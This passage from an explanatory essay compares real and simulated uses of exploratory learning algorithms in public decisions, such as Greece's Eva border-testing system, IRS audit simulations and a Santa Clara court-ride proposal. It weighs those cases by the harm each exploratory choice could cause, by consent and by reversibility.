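No taxpayer was audited because of these simulations. Henderson and colleagues say the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related work into its selection methods, which is a smaller step than letting a bandit algorithm choose whom to audit.

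In the summer of 2020, Greece let a learning system called Eva decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19, as Bastani and colleagues (2021) describe in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Travellers filled in a form the day before arrival with their age, sex and place of departure. Eva estimated how common infection was among similar travellers, added a bonus where the estimate was uncertain, and divided the available tests among 40 entry points. In the peak season, border staff tested about 17% of the roughly 42,000 people who arrived each day.

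When Eva explored, it gave a traveller a swab that would otherwise have gone to someone from a riskier place. The test took the traveller a few minutes, and the greater harm fell on anyone who caught the virus from an infected person who went untested. Exploration was necessary because infection rates abroad changed within days, and a country that looked safe last week would go on looking safe if nobody tested its travellers. Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. They based this estimate on Eva's own data, since Greece did not run random testing alongside it.

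Eva is the clearest example here of a government exploring on the public with a live algorithm. *Beyond Ads*, by Henderson and colleagues, mentions another case, in which a public-health authority used a simple bandit to divide tests among neighbourhoods. The authority preferred a simple method partly because staff could more easily check whether it worked.

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) presents a proposal that has been tested only in simulation. It imagines that the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, has a limited budget for free rides to court. A client who misses a hearing may face a warrant and weeks or months in jail. The office would not know at first whom a ride would help most, and earlier research on medical appointments suggested that offering rides to everyone might not raise attendance. Exploring would mean giving a ride to a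 client with a lower estimated benefit while one with a higher estimate went without.

The simulations used 22,283 real cases from 2017 to 2019, but the rides and their effects were invented. In the opening example, every client with a ride gets to court and each mile costs $5. The policy that gets the most attendance per dollar would then spend $7.40 on the average white client and $5.38 on the average Vietnamese client, who tends to live farther from the courthouse. The proposed method lets officials state how much attendance they would give up to narrow such a gap, and it learns by exploring within the budget. While learning, it produced better outcomes for the simulated participants than an ordinary randomised trial did, and it often found a good policy sooner. The simulations can't show whether real clients would behave like the simulated ones.

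### What separates these cases

| Case | Worst direct result of an exploratory choice | Consent | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMO in newborns | Death | In Boston, only from parents of babies assigned to ECMO | Carried out |
| Sepsis doses | Death | Not applicable | Learned from records |
| Bail scores | Cash bail that seeing the score might have prevented, or the reverse | Defendants did not know their group | Carried out |
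| Nigerian loans | Default and loss of further credit | For the later survey | Carried out |
| Oralytics | An unwanted or missing message | Yes | Carried out |
| Random tax audits | A long audit of an honest taxpayer | No | Carried out, but bandit selection only simulated |
| Greek border tests | A needless swab, or a missed infection | No | Carried out |
| Santa Clara rides | A missed hearing and possibly jail | Not applicable | Simulated |

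The most dangerous experiment in the table went ahead three times, so severity alone doesn't explain what people have allowed. Unlike Ella's lender, the ECMO researchers could point to a dispute among experts about whether the apparently worse option really was worse. That justification weakened as the evidence grew, and critics complained that the Boston team relied on it for too long.

Where there was no such dispute, exploration against the system's own estimate has mostly been limited to small harms, such as a message, a swab or an audit that finds no tax owed. The stakes have been higher when the exploratory decision granted something. The Nigerian company gave loans, and the employer in Cowgill's study gave interviews, to people they would otherwise have refused. The main exception is the Manhattan project, which withheld recommendations that its own staff thought were justified. No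 lender in these studies refused qualified applicants at random.

Consent predicts whether exploration was allowed less well than research ethics might suggest. Oralytics had full consent, although consent was least necessary there. Travellers and taxpayers had no choice, and the Nigerian applicants learned of the study after the lottery. The tax agency instead had a legal duty to measure, and Greece was responding to an epidemic. The private lenders had only their general freedom to lend to whomever they liked.

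Reversibility matters most when results also arrive quickly. The Greek system received test results within a day or two, so it could drop a bad guess before wasting many swabs. A parole board would wait years for results and would make hundreds more decisions under the same policy in the meantime. The ECMO researchers also got results quickly, but they could not reverse a baby's death.

All these comparisons rely on published cases. Universities and health agencies report their experiments, but a company that refused good customers at random would have good reason not to. The Nigerian lender's trial became public because economists took part, and the paper mentions the company's many other experiments only briefly.
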